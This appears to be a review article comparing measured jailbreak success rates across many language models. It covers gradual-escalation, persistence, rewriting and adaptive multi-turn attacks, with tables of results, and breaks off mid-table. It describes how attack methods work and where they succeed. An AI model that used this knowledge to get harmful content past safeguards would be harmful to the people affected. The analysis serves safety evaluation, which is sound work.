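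A fixed script can make a model look safer than it is because it cannot adapt, as the 2024 replays of Crescendo conversations showed. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) measured this effect across four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. An automated search varied jailbreak prompts and kept the most effective ones for each model. When Mitra ran the search afresh on each generation, 21.3% of the resulting attacks drew harmful content from Gemma 1, 19.0% from Gemma 2, 33.7% from Gemma 3 and 12.3% from Gemma 4. When Mitra replayed attacks developed for one generation on another, only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded.

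A fixed test built from the Gemma 3 attacks would have shown the success rate falling from 33.7% to 2.4% on Gemma 4, a drop of 93%. With a new search for Gemma 4, the drop was 64%, so the fixed test greatly exaggerates the improvement. This is partly because the search keeps whatever works on its own target, but a real attacker would do the same. Only one of the six types of attack in the search was multi-turn, and Mitra ran it three times per model, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

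Fixed tests can still show the correct direction of change. A plain list of 400 harmful requests, sent without any search, produced the same pattern at lower levels (5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%), although Mitra writes that fixed tests would miss Gemma 3's decline entirely. The list was not built from attacks on any one of the four models, so it was probably a fairer basis for comparison than replayed attacks would have been.

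Another problem is that models may become familiar with published attacks. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, warns that test prompts can leak into the data used for safety training. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps its attacks private to limit this. Three of the eight models tested gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised harmful requests than to the same requests in plain form. These models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model would do well on familiar attacks but might do badly on one with an unfamiliar style. The benchmark used single prompts, but a model could learn to recognize a standard escalating script in the same way.

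There is some evidence that older conversation scripts have become weaker tests. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a new set of 10,389 scripted conversations with four older sets, including the one Scale AI published in 2024. On GPT-4.1 mini, the Scale AI conversations succeeded 40.2% of the time according to one automated judge and 70.1% according to another. The new set reached 74.8% and 80.4%. Developers may have trained on the older material. Song and colleagues also chose conversations for the new set largely because they had already worked on a panel of models, so high rates were to be expected.

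In some of these tests, the results depended more on the judge than on the script. On another of the older sets, GPT-4.1 mini's rate was 1.9% with one of the same two judges and 55.2% with the other.

High success rates on a fixed script are therefore stronger evidence than low ones. GPT-5 complied with 43.9% of the final requests about illegal activities even though the script could not adapt to its replies, and an attacker who could adapt would probably do at least as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.2% is much weaker evidence that it resists gradual escalation. Song and colleagues found that the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave harmful replies to between 40.1% and 67.8% of the Scale AI conversations, depending on the judge. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did much worse against an adaptive attacker.

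## Fifteen closed models under one test in 2026

The Gemini 3 Pro result comes from a test that Cisco, a networking and security company, published in May 2026. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 15 closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model faced attacks that adapted to its replies. The 15 include four pairs of a model and its direct successor, so the study can show whether recent updates changed resistance to these attacks.

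### What Cisco measured

In the single-turn tests, Cisco sent each model 2,006 prompts, or 30,090 in all. In the multi-turn tests, it made 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. These attacks used five strategies: gradual escalation (which Cisco calls Crescendo), role-play, misleading context, splitting a request into parts, and reframing a request after a refusal. The overall multi-turn rates combine all five, so they measure resistance to persistent attackers in general rather than to gradual escalation alone.

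Cisco tested the models without product filters or system prompts, which are the standing instructions a product gives its model. However, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced Cisco's public leaderboard of model security, warn that some cloud services apply filters that testers cannot turn off. Some results may therefore partly reflect those filters.

The prohibited requests varied a lot in severity. Across all the models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 61.33% of the time for murder, 48.00% for branded content and 3.70% for bomb threats, though each figure is based on only 54 to 75 attacks. Single-turn attacks succeeded most often for hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. A model's overall success rate covers all these kinds of request, so a 25% rate does not mean that the model gave out weapons instructions a quarter of the time. Cisco also chose prompts partly because they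 had a high success rate, so the results do not measure how often ordinary misuse succeeds.

The labels are the least certain part of the study. Conley and Chang took them from Cisco's existing test records without re-examining them, and they do not report how often judges agreed or how much of the judging was done by people. Zhang and colleagues showed that the choice of judge can change a measured rate severalfold, so the absolute rates here could be far off. Comparisons between two versions from the same developer are more reliable, provided the judge makes similar mistakes on both.

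Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells AI Defense, a product that tests AI systems and puts guardrails around them. In its summary of the study, Cisco concludes that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model" and mentions the product by name. In November 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced a commercial tie between Cisco and one of the developers it had tested. A seller of guardrails benefits if models in general look vulnerable, but it has no obvious reason to favour one version of a model over the next. The five developers did not immediately respond to CFO Dive's request for comment.

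### The results for each model

Cisco's text gives all the multi-turn rates but only some of the single-turn ones. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) gives the single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6. Three others follow from leaderboard scores quoted in Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*, because each score is the average of a model's resistance to single-turn and multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, scored 89.1% overall and resisted 87.82% of multi-turn attacks, so it must have resisted about 90.4% of single-turn attacks, an attack success rate of about 9.6%. For two Claude models, the table gives the range Cisco reports for the whole Claude family.

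| Model | Developer | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.6% | 16.20% |
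| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19–3.64% | 13.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 2.19–3.64% | 13.36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | about 2.6% | 12.97% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | about 9.6% | 12.61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | about 9.6% | 12.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The multi-turn rates range from 7.89% to 88.30%, far more than chance could explain. The order near the bottom of the table is much less certain. Nova 2 Lite has the lowest rate, but its 3.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is within the margin of error, which is about 3.8 points even on the most favourable assumptions.

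Twelve of the 15 models had a higher rate in the multi-turn half. The differences between the two halves, which Conley and Chang call their most consequential finding, do not measure the effect of conversation, because Cisco, unlike Kumarappan and Mujoo, did not use the same requests in both halves, and an attacker in a conversation gets more than one try.

Attacks on Amazon's Nova Lite succeeded 63.61% of the time with single prompts and 28.87% in conversation. With the same goals, a competent attacker's multi-turn rate could not be much lower than the single-turn rate, because the attacker could open the conversation with a single prompt that works. Cisco's single-turn attacks must therefore have suited the Nova models better than its multi-turn attacks did, or aimed at easier goals. Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which includes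 Nova 2 Lite, the model with the lowest multi-turn rate of all.

The test shows that a model's single-turn attack success rate is a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks over a conversation. GPT-5.4 resisted single prompts better than its smaller siblings, Mini and Nano, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it about twice as often.

Cisco's published rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. Conley and Chang describe an attack as an interactive attempt that can adapt across turns, but they also write that the success labels belong to records of individual responses, so it is unclear whether the attacks within a conversation were separate attempts or successive messages. The share of conversations with at least one success could be much higher than the published rate. For GPT-5.4, it would be 24.68% if all the attacks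 in a conversation had the same outcome, and about 74% if their outcomes were independent.

### Gradual escalation compared with other strategies

Gradual escalation was the least successful of the five strategies. Across the 15 models, it succeeded 20.04% of the time, compared with 29.89% for role-play, the most successful. The average for all multi-turn attacks was about 27.5%. If Cisco used each strategy about equally often, the other three averaged about 29%, so gradual escalation was well below all the others.

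The models also varied widely around the 20.04% average. For every strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79.51 percentage points apart, so gradual escalation must have succeeded at least 79.51% of the time against one model. The other 14 therefore averaged at most about 16%.

Cisco's earlier test of open-weight models had different results. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with 1,024 single prompts each and with multi-turn attacks written by an attacker model. Another language model judged the replies.

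| Open-weight model | Single-turn | All multi-turn | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 92.69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% | 85.28% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% | 89.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 80.19% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% | 49.21% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.42% | 48.36% | 50.32% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% | 38.31% |
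| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% | 23.90% |

The five strategies were about equally successful on these models, with averages from 61.7% to 65.7%, and gradual escalation averaged 63.7%. Developers of closed models may have trained specifically against this well-known attack. Cisco may also have changed its version of the attack between the two studies, or the attacker may have needed longer conversations to succeed against models that refuse more readily. Neither study tests these explanations.

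Multi-turn attacks of all kinds had an average success rate of 64.2% on the open-weight models and 27.5% on the closed ones. The studies used different numbers of prompts and very different models, some of them small, so this gap does not measure progress between November 2025 and May 2026. It also does not show that keeping a model's weights private makes the model itself safer, since the closed group includes both the model with the lowest rate in either study and two of the most vulnerable.

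Chang and colleagues report that multi-turn attacks were 2 to 10 times as successful as single-turn ones, but the ratios in their table range from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4.

Cisco also argues from both studies that single-turn and multi-turn rates tend to differ less for developers that publicly emphasize safety. The November study used Google as an example because Gemma's rates differed by only 10.5 points. In the May study, however, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the largest increase from single-turn to multi-turn of any model, at 55.25 points. Because each study included only one Google model and the results differed so much, the evidence for a link to company priorities is weak.

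### From one version to the next

The four pairs of successive models are the most useful part of the May study for judging whether vulnerability is falling. Conley and Chang calculate each model's published margin of error with the usual formula for independent attempts, counting each attack as one attempt. But attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. Most kinds of request had five attacks per model, close to the average number per conversation, so each conversation probably covered only one kind, and a model that gives way once on a subject may well do so again a few messages later.

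In statistics, the standard correction for grouped data multiplies the margin of error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attacks per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of attacks in the same conversation. If ρ is 0, the attacks are independent and the margin does not change. If ρ is 1, all the attacks in a conversation have the same outcome. The test of each model then contains only about 97 independent results instead of 466, and with m at 4.8 the margin grows by a factor of about 2.2. Cisco does not publish ρ, so the table gives the margin on each change at both extremes. It assumes that Cisco divided the attacks evenly among the models.

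| Earlier and later model | Earlier rate | Later rate | Change (points) | Margin if ρ = 0 | Margin if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 23.50% | 24.68% | +1.2 | ±5.5 | ±12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 11.16% | 16.20% | +5.0 | ±4.4 | ±9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 12.97% | 13.36% | +0.4 | ±4.3 | ±9.5 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | 28.87% | 7.89% | −21.0 | ±4.8 | ±10.5 |

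Only the improvement from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite is clearly larger than sampling error. It exceeds even the wider margin, and the single-turn rate also fell, from 63.61% to 34.05%. Cisco does not explain the improvement. Amazon may have trained the newer model better, or a filter that Cisco could not turn off may have blocked some of the attacks.

The changes for GPT and Claude Sonnet are well within the margin of error. Resistance may still have changed, because the test could easily have missed a difference of three or four points in either direction.

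OpenAI's single-turn success rate fell from 4.74% for GPT-5.2 to 2.74% for GPT-5.4, a drop of 2.0 points with a margin of error of about 1.2 points if the prompts are independent. Judged by single prompts alone, the newer model would seem over 40% less vulnerable, but the test found no improvement in conversation. This would be expected if OpenAI's additional safety training mostly covered isolated requests, though the study includes no information about how OpenAI trained either model.

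The Claude Opus pair is the hardest to interpret. Its rise of 5.0 points exceeds the narrower margin, but a correlation of only about 0.08 between attacks in the same conversation would make the margin wider than the rise. With four pairs tested, one could also exceed its margin by chance. Even if none of the models had really changed, the chance of this happening at least once in four independent comparisons would be about 19%.

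However, Opus 4.6 also did worse on single prompts, where the rate rose from 2.19% to about 3.6%. That 1.4-point rise is larger than its margin of about 1.0, again assuming independent prompts. Opus 4.6 was probably somewhat easier to attack than Opus 4.5, but the multi-turn results alone do not establish this.

Cisco could narrow these margins without running new attacks by using Miller's question-by-question comparison, which applies because both models in a pair faced the same prompts. The comparison requires individual results, but the study reports only totals for each model.

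### A snapshot without an older model

These results don't show how vulnerability has changed since the GPT-4 era. The test includes no model from that time, and the 2024 results for GPT-4 came from tests too different to compare. Conley and Chang describe their study as a snapshot and list repeated tests over time as future work.

The pairs cover too little time to fill the gap. Three are updates within a generation, a few months apart, and the two Nova models are about a year apart. An improvement of two points per update would add up to 20 points over ten updates, but a test of this size would probably miss it at every step. For models on which around 15% of attacks succeed, Cisco would need about 2,450 independent attacks per model to measure a change with a margin of error of two points.

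Cisco's leaderboard could eventually provide a longer record, since Cisco adds models as developers release them. *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it opened on 23 March 2026 with Claude models in eight of the top ten places. Shvartsman describes a slightly later ranking, in which GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had entered the top ten. The scores Shvartsman quotes for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 match those in the May study, so the leaderboard does not independently confirm that study. Neither account includes models from later in 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

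The leaderboard's main score is also a poor measure of resistance in conversation, because half of it comes from single prompts. GPT-5.4's two rates give it a combined score of about 86%. That is "Excellent" on the scale described by Sambamoorthy and colleagues, which starts that rating at 85%, even though nearly a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded.

In July 2026, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from the main consumer chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, but this appears to be the May study's figure for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, which covers all kinds of prohibited request. The July finding is evidence that gradual escalation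 could still work on a very serious subject, but it does not show how often.

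## Whether escalation does more than repeated asking

A conversation gives an attacker more chances to succeed, and its earlier messages may also make a harmful request seem acceptable. If the extra chances explain most of the success of multi-turn attacks, gradual escalation adds little to repeated asking, and training a model to refuse single requests more reliably would largely solve the problem.

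### The effect of extra tries

The earlier formula for small risks that add up over several turns also applies to repeated tries. If each of k independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In Cisco's test of 15 closed models, GPT-5.4 complied with 2.74% of single prompts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9726^10, or about 24.3%. Conley and Chang measured 24.68% for multi-turn attacks. On these figures alone, conversation seems to add nothing beyond the extra tries.

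However, Conley and Chang do not report how many messages a typical attack contained, so ten is only a guess. It is much too high for most of the other models. The last column of the table gives the number of tries that would produce the measured rate.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn, measured | Formula, ten tries | Tries needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 24.3% | 10.2 |
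| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 86.4% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 38.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 19.9% | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 98.5% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | 30.7% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 93.6% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.18% | 63.6% | 1.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 98.4% | 0.2 |

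About five tries would explain the multi-turn success rates of GPT-5.2, both Claude models and Grok with reasoning off, but the figure is twice as high for GPT-5.4 and barely more than one for GPT-5.4 Mini. Extra tries cannot explain why Nova 2 Lite's multi-turn rate is lower than its single-turn rate, because they can only raise the success rate.

The formula also assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. If each request has a 2.74% chance on every try, ten tries raise the success rate to 24.3%. But if 2.74% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 2.74%. Real models are somewhere in between, so the formula gives an upper limit for plain repetition, though an attacker who learns from each refusal could exceed it.

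Finally, the formula assumes that single prompts are comparable to the messages in a conversation. But Cisco used different requests in the two halves of its test, and many of the single prompts were already disguised. The first few messages in an escalating conversation are also harmless, so they are not really attempts to reach the goal.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) provide a cleaner check in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They ran two multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, for five turns on 159 HarmBench goals, then continued the failed conversations for up to five more. In X-Teaming, several models plan and revise the conversation together. ActorBreaker builds its messages around people or things connected with the subject. If the second five turns were as effective as a fresh, independent attack, the total success rate would be 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the rate after the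 first five.

| Model | X-Teaming: 5 turns | 10 turns | Formula | ActorBreaker: 5 turns | 10 turns | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 96.2% | 32.7% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 89.7% | 37.1% | 57.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 71.4% | 26.4% | 46.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.1% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 21.3% |
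| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 27.9% | 13.2% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 25.7% | 8.2% | 15.1% | 15.7% |

For ActorBreaker, the formula is within three points of the measured rate on five of the six models, so the extra turns worked much like a second try. For X-Teaming, the formula overestimates the rate on all six by 4 to 17 points, probably because the goals remaining after the first five turns were harder. More turns clearly help an attacker, but this test cannot show whether a conversation works better than the same number of separate requests.

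### Persistence compared with escalation

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested repeated asking directly in *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods. They used 100 harmful goals and four models from 2024. In the first condition, they made each request once. In the second, they repeated refused requests with minor rewording, up to ten times. In the third, they used an escalating attack, Foot-In-The-Door, with at most ten turns. GPT-4o judged all the replies. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for ten independent tries at the direct request.

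| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation | Formula, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40.1% |

Asking again added only two to six points, far less than the formula gives. A model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again, so the tries are far from independent.

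The formula comes close to the escalation rate on three of the four models, but only by coincidence. Repeated asking succeeded just 18% of the time on GPT-4o, yet someone who saw only the direct and escalation results could easily conclude that escalation was just repetition. The formula's match for GPT-5.4 in Cisco's data is therefore very weak evidence that the model's multi-turn rate comes from extra tries.

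However, this experiment tested a weak form of repeated asking. The retries seem to have taken place within one conversation, so the model's earlier refusals remained in its context, and the wording changed only slightly. A more skilful attacker who starts a new conversation each time does better. PAIR, which repeatedly rewords a single request, came fairly close to Crescendo on GPT-4 in the 2024 tests.

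The size of escalation's lead also depends on the judge. The success rate of Foot-In-The-Door, the rival to Crescendo, fell sharply on GPT-4o when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. Li and colleagues used a different judge for all three conditions, but an escalating conversation produces many borderline replies that a lenient judge could count as successes. With a stricter judge, the lead over persistence might be much smaller than 53 points.

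Song and colleagues also found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims. But they grouped the conversations by the number of turns needed for a successful jailbreak, so they compared single prompts with conversations already known to work.

### The order of the questions

Escalation could work better than repeated asking because a friendly conversation on a related subject makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, whether or not the questions become gradually more harmful. Kumarappan and Mujoo could not rule this out with their scripts.

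A second experiment by Li and colleagues tested whether escalation does more than repeated asking. They asked seven older open-weight models a series of lead-up questions before each of 50 harmful requests. The questions became steadily more harmful, stayed at a low level of harm, or covered the whole range of harm in random order. The number of turns was the same each time.

| Model | Rising | Low throughout | Random order |
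|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Average | 89% | 77% | 60% |

Escalating questions tied with low-level questions on the two Vicuna models and with randomly ordered questions on Mistral, although Li and colleagues conclude that escalation was the most effective on every model. On five of the seven models, low-level questions came within ten points of escalation, so most of the effect on those models did not require escalation.

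Llama 3 is the clearest exception. Escalation beat both alternatives by at least 34 points, about twice the margin of error for 50 requests. On Gemma 2, escalation clearly beat low-level questions but not random order.

These two models were also the hardest to jailbreak early on. In a related experiment with four evenly spaced steps, the success rate after the first step was 0% on Llama 3 and 8% on Gemma 2, compared with 98% on Vicuna 7B. Escalation may therefore matter most for models that rarely comply at the first step. If so, it would be more relevant to current frontier models than the averages suggest, but this is speculative because none of the seven models is a frontier model.

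The size of the steps mattered too. Li and colleagues tested seven four-step sequences that began and ended at the same levels of harm but spaced the steps differently. On Llama 3, the final success rate ranged from 20% to 96% depending on the spacing, and a spacing that worked well on one model could work badly on another.

Small differences in these experiments are not reliable. On ChatGLM, steadily escalating questions succeeded 74% of the time in one experiment and 96% in the other, although the set-ups were similar.

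### How much of the conversation an attack needs

Wei and colleagues tested how much of a successful conversation was necessary. They removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest set of final messages that reached the same harmfulness score.

In 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, an average of 51% of the messages, or between two and three, were enough for the attack to succeed. In two-turn attacks the average was 73%, which implies that the last message worked by itself in about 54% of cases. A second attack, tested on Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results.

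Many of the early messages therefore seem to help the attacker find the right words, and the model does not need to have seen them for the attack to work. That part of a multi-turn attack resembles repeated asking. But longer attacks usually still needed more than one message, so the build-up also contributed to their success.

The method probably underestimates the length of the necessary part. Wei and colleagues counted the shortest version that worked, but a short version can work by luck because the target writes new replies each time. They acknowledge that repeating each replay would give a more robust estimate.

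### Attacks with the same budget

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues tested five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3, each under a generous and a tight budget. The generous budget followed each attack's original design, while the tight one gave every attack ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn.

The table's second column shows the average change across the four models when the budget was tightened, as scored by each attack's own judge. The last two columns show success rates under the tight budget, counting an attack as successful only if all three judges agreed.

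| Attack | Change with tight budget (points) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | +0.8 | 67.3% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | −23.3 | 59.8% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | −20.3 | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | −29.3 | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | −4.4 | 17.6% | 7.6% |

Three of the attacks lost 20 points or more, so a good part of their original success came from extra searching, but Crescendo lost nothing. With the same budget and judge, the attacks' success rates on GPT-4o still ranged from 17.6% to 67.3%, and the number of tries cannot explain that difference.

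Zhang and colleagues then swapped components between the attacks. Crescendo succeeded much less often when they replaced its method of writing messages with another attack's. Changing the rules for when to retry or restart had a smaller effect. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, both write each message in response to the conversation so far.

Li and colleagues found a similar benefit from adaptation. They compared three versions of X-Teaming, all with seven turns and the same number of retries. A version that followed one fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-4o and 27% on Gemini 3.1 Flash. A version in which an attacker model chose the next move based on the whole conversation succeeded 82% and 47% of the time. Because the versions differed in several ways, adaptation may not account for the whole increase.

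One of Zhang and colleagues' results does favour the resampling explanation. They ran Crescendo's single strategy repeatedly, with some randomness in the wording, and compared it with X-Teaming's messages, which followed a different strategy on each run. After enough runs, the two reached about the same success rate. An attacker may therefore gain as much from repeating one good approach as from inventing new ones. But each run was a whole conversation, and the benchmark did not test repeated single requests, so this does not show that they would work as well.

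### Rewriting a request

An attacker can also adapt without building up a conversation. In a rewriting attack, an attacker model takes the refusal, changes the request and sends the new version as the first message of a fresh conversation. In the homework example, the pupil would ask for the whole essay in ten different ways, each in a new chat. The target model has no record of the earlier tries, whereas in gradual escalation every step is in the conversation and the target could in principle detect where the steps lead.

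Rewriting and escalation therefore call for different defences. The model has to recognize a harmful request each time it is rewritten, or the provider has to connect the separate conversations. Escalation requires the model or a filter to judge the conversation as a whole.

The June 2026 version of Franco's study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how well rewriting works on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. It counted a success when two of three judges agreed. Its rates are higher than those given earlier, which came from a stricter panel of five.

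| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which develops several rewritten requests at once and drops the weak ones | 11.51% | 6.10% |
| PAIR | 7.98% | 4.30% |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.67% | 0.54% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.18% | 0.04% |

The PAIR figures cover only some harm categories, and different ones for each model, so they are not a fair comparison of the two models.

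Most successful rewrites came within the first one or two rounds of refinement, and Franco concludes that further rounds help the attacker little. But PAIR ran eight parallel streams, so even two rounds could involve 16 prompts.

The early successes are further evidence that tries are not independent. If every goal had the same 3% chance of success in each round, 3.0% of goals would succeed in the first round, 2.9% in the second and 2.8% in the third. Instead, new successes had fallen sharply by the third round. Some goals were evidently easy and the rest much harder. Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on 27.6% of goals about child safety but only 3.0% of those about intellectual property.

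The study didn't test an escalating attack, so it cannot show whether escalation would have succeeded against these models more often than repeated asking. It shows that a model that detects every escalation could still be vulnerable to an attacker who starts again after each refusal.

### What a falling multi-turn rate can mean

A newer model can have a lower multi-turn attack success rate because it is more likely to refuse at every step or because it is better at recognizing where a conversation is heading. Being more likely to refuse would also help against single prompts and rewriting, while recognizing the direction of a conversation might help only in conversation.

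The multi-turn success rate alone does not show whether escalation does more than repeated asking. If tries were independent, lowering the chance of success per try from 2.8% to 1.4% would lower the rate over ten tries from about 25% to 13%, even if the model ignored the direction of the conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' test with equal budgets, the success rates of all five attacks fell by 9 to 49 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Without single-turn results for the same goals, the drop could reflect better resistance to escalation or only a lower chance of success per try.

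Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripts do include that comparison. On illegal activities, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o only when the final request followed the earlier conversation. This suggests that GPT-5 handled the conversation better, at least for this one script.

Cisco's results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, by contrast, suggest that escalation does more than repeated asking, because only the single-turn success rate fell. If a multi-turn attack were equivalent to 5.5 independent tries, the number that fits GPT-5.2's results, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would have been about 14%, more than ten points below the measured rate. That gap is larger than chance would explain if Cisco's attacks were independent, but chance might explain it if outcomes within a conversation were strongly correlated.

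To properly separate the effect of escalation from that of repeated asking, a tester would need to give two successive frontier models the same goals in four forms: a single request, repeated requests in fresh sessions, a conversation that stays harmless until the final request, and one that escalates. The attempt budget and the judge would also need to stay the same. None of these studies did this.

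## What developers' system cards report

Developers could compare their old and new models more easily than outsiders could, because they keep the old ones and can switch off the filters around them. They publish some of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's recent cards include a direct test of gradual escalation, in which a simulated user tries to lead the model step by step into giving harmful responses.

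Multi-turn testing is a fairly new part of the cards. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* for Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) has a section on single-turn tests but no separate one on multi-turn tests. The Opus 4.5 card, published three months later, has about a page on multi-turn testing, and the Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, has about seven.

### How Anthropic tests a conversation

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes how Anthropic tests its models in simulated conversations. Its policy experts write a specification for each test case, setting out the persona, aims and tactics of an imaginary user. Claude Opus 4.6 then writes the user's messages, and the model being tested replies. Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric for the relevant area of harm and reports the appropriate response rate, which is the share of conversations in which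 the model behaved appropriately throughout.

A single inappropriate reply fails a conversation, so subtracting the appropriate response rate from 100% gives the share of conversations with at least one such reply. This share is similar to an attack success rate but includes milder failures. In Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, most of the child safety lapses fell short of ideal behaviour without being actively harmful. The rubrics also differ between subjects, so an appropriate response rate of 84% on one is not necessarily worse than 90% on another.

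Opus 4.6 simulated the user in the cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so all the models in them faced the same attacker. This makes comparisons fairer, but by September the attacker was several releases older than the newest model it was testing. It may also have held back in its attacks. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" attacker, a version of a model without safeguards, for its cybersecurity tests, but the cards describe the simulated user only as Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 sometimes held back, as GPT-4 did when judging replies in the Crescendo study, the published rates are too favourable.

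Anthropic runs each test twice, once on the bare model that software developers get through the API (the interface for building products on the model) and once with the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. Both setups leave out the real-time filters and later monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products, so the results mostly reflect the safeguards built into the model.

Without the system prompt, the results for Opus 5 combine runs with reasoning mode on and off, while on claude.ai Opus 5 always reasons. A difference between its two rates could therefore come partly from reasoning. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 always reason in both configurations, so their rates are easier to compare.

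### Child safety and elections

The cards give exact multi-turn rates in their text for two subjects relevant to misuse, child safety and elections. The table lists the models roughly in order of release and uses the latest figure for any model that appears in several cards. Most of these latest figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September.

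| Model | Child safety: no system prompt | With system prompt | Elections: no system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
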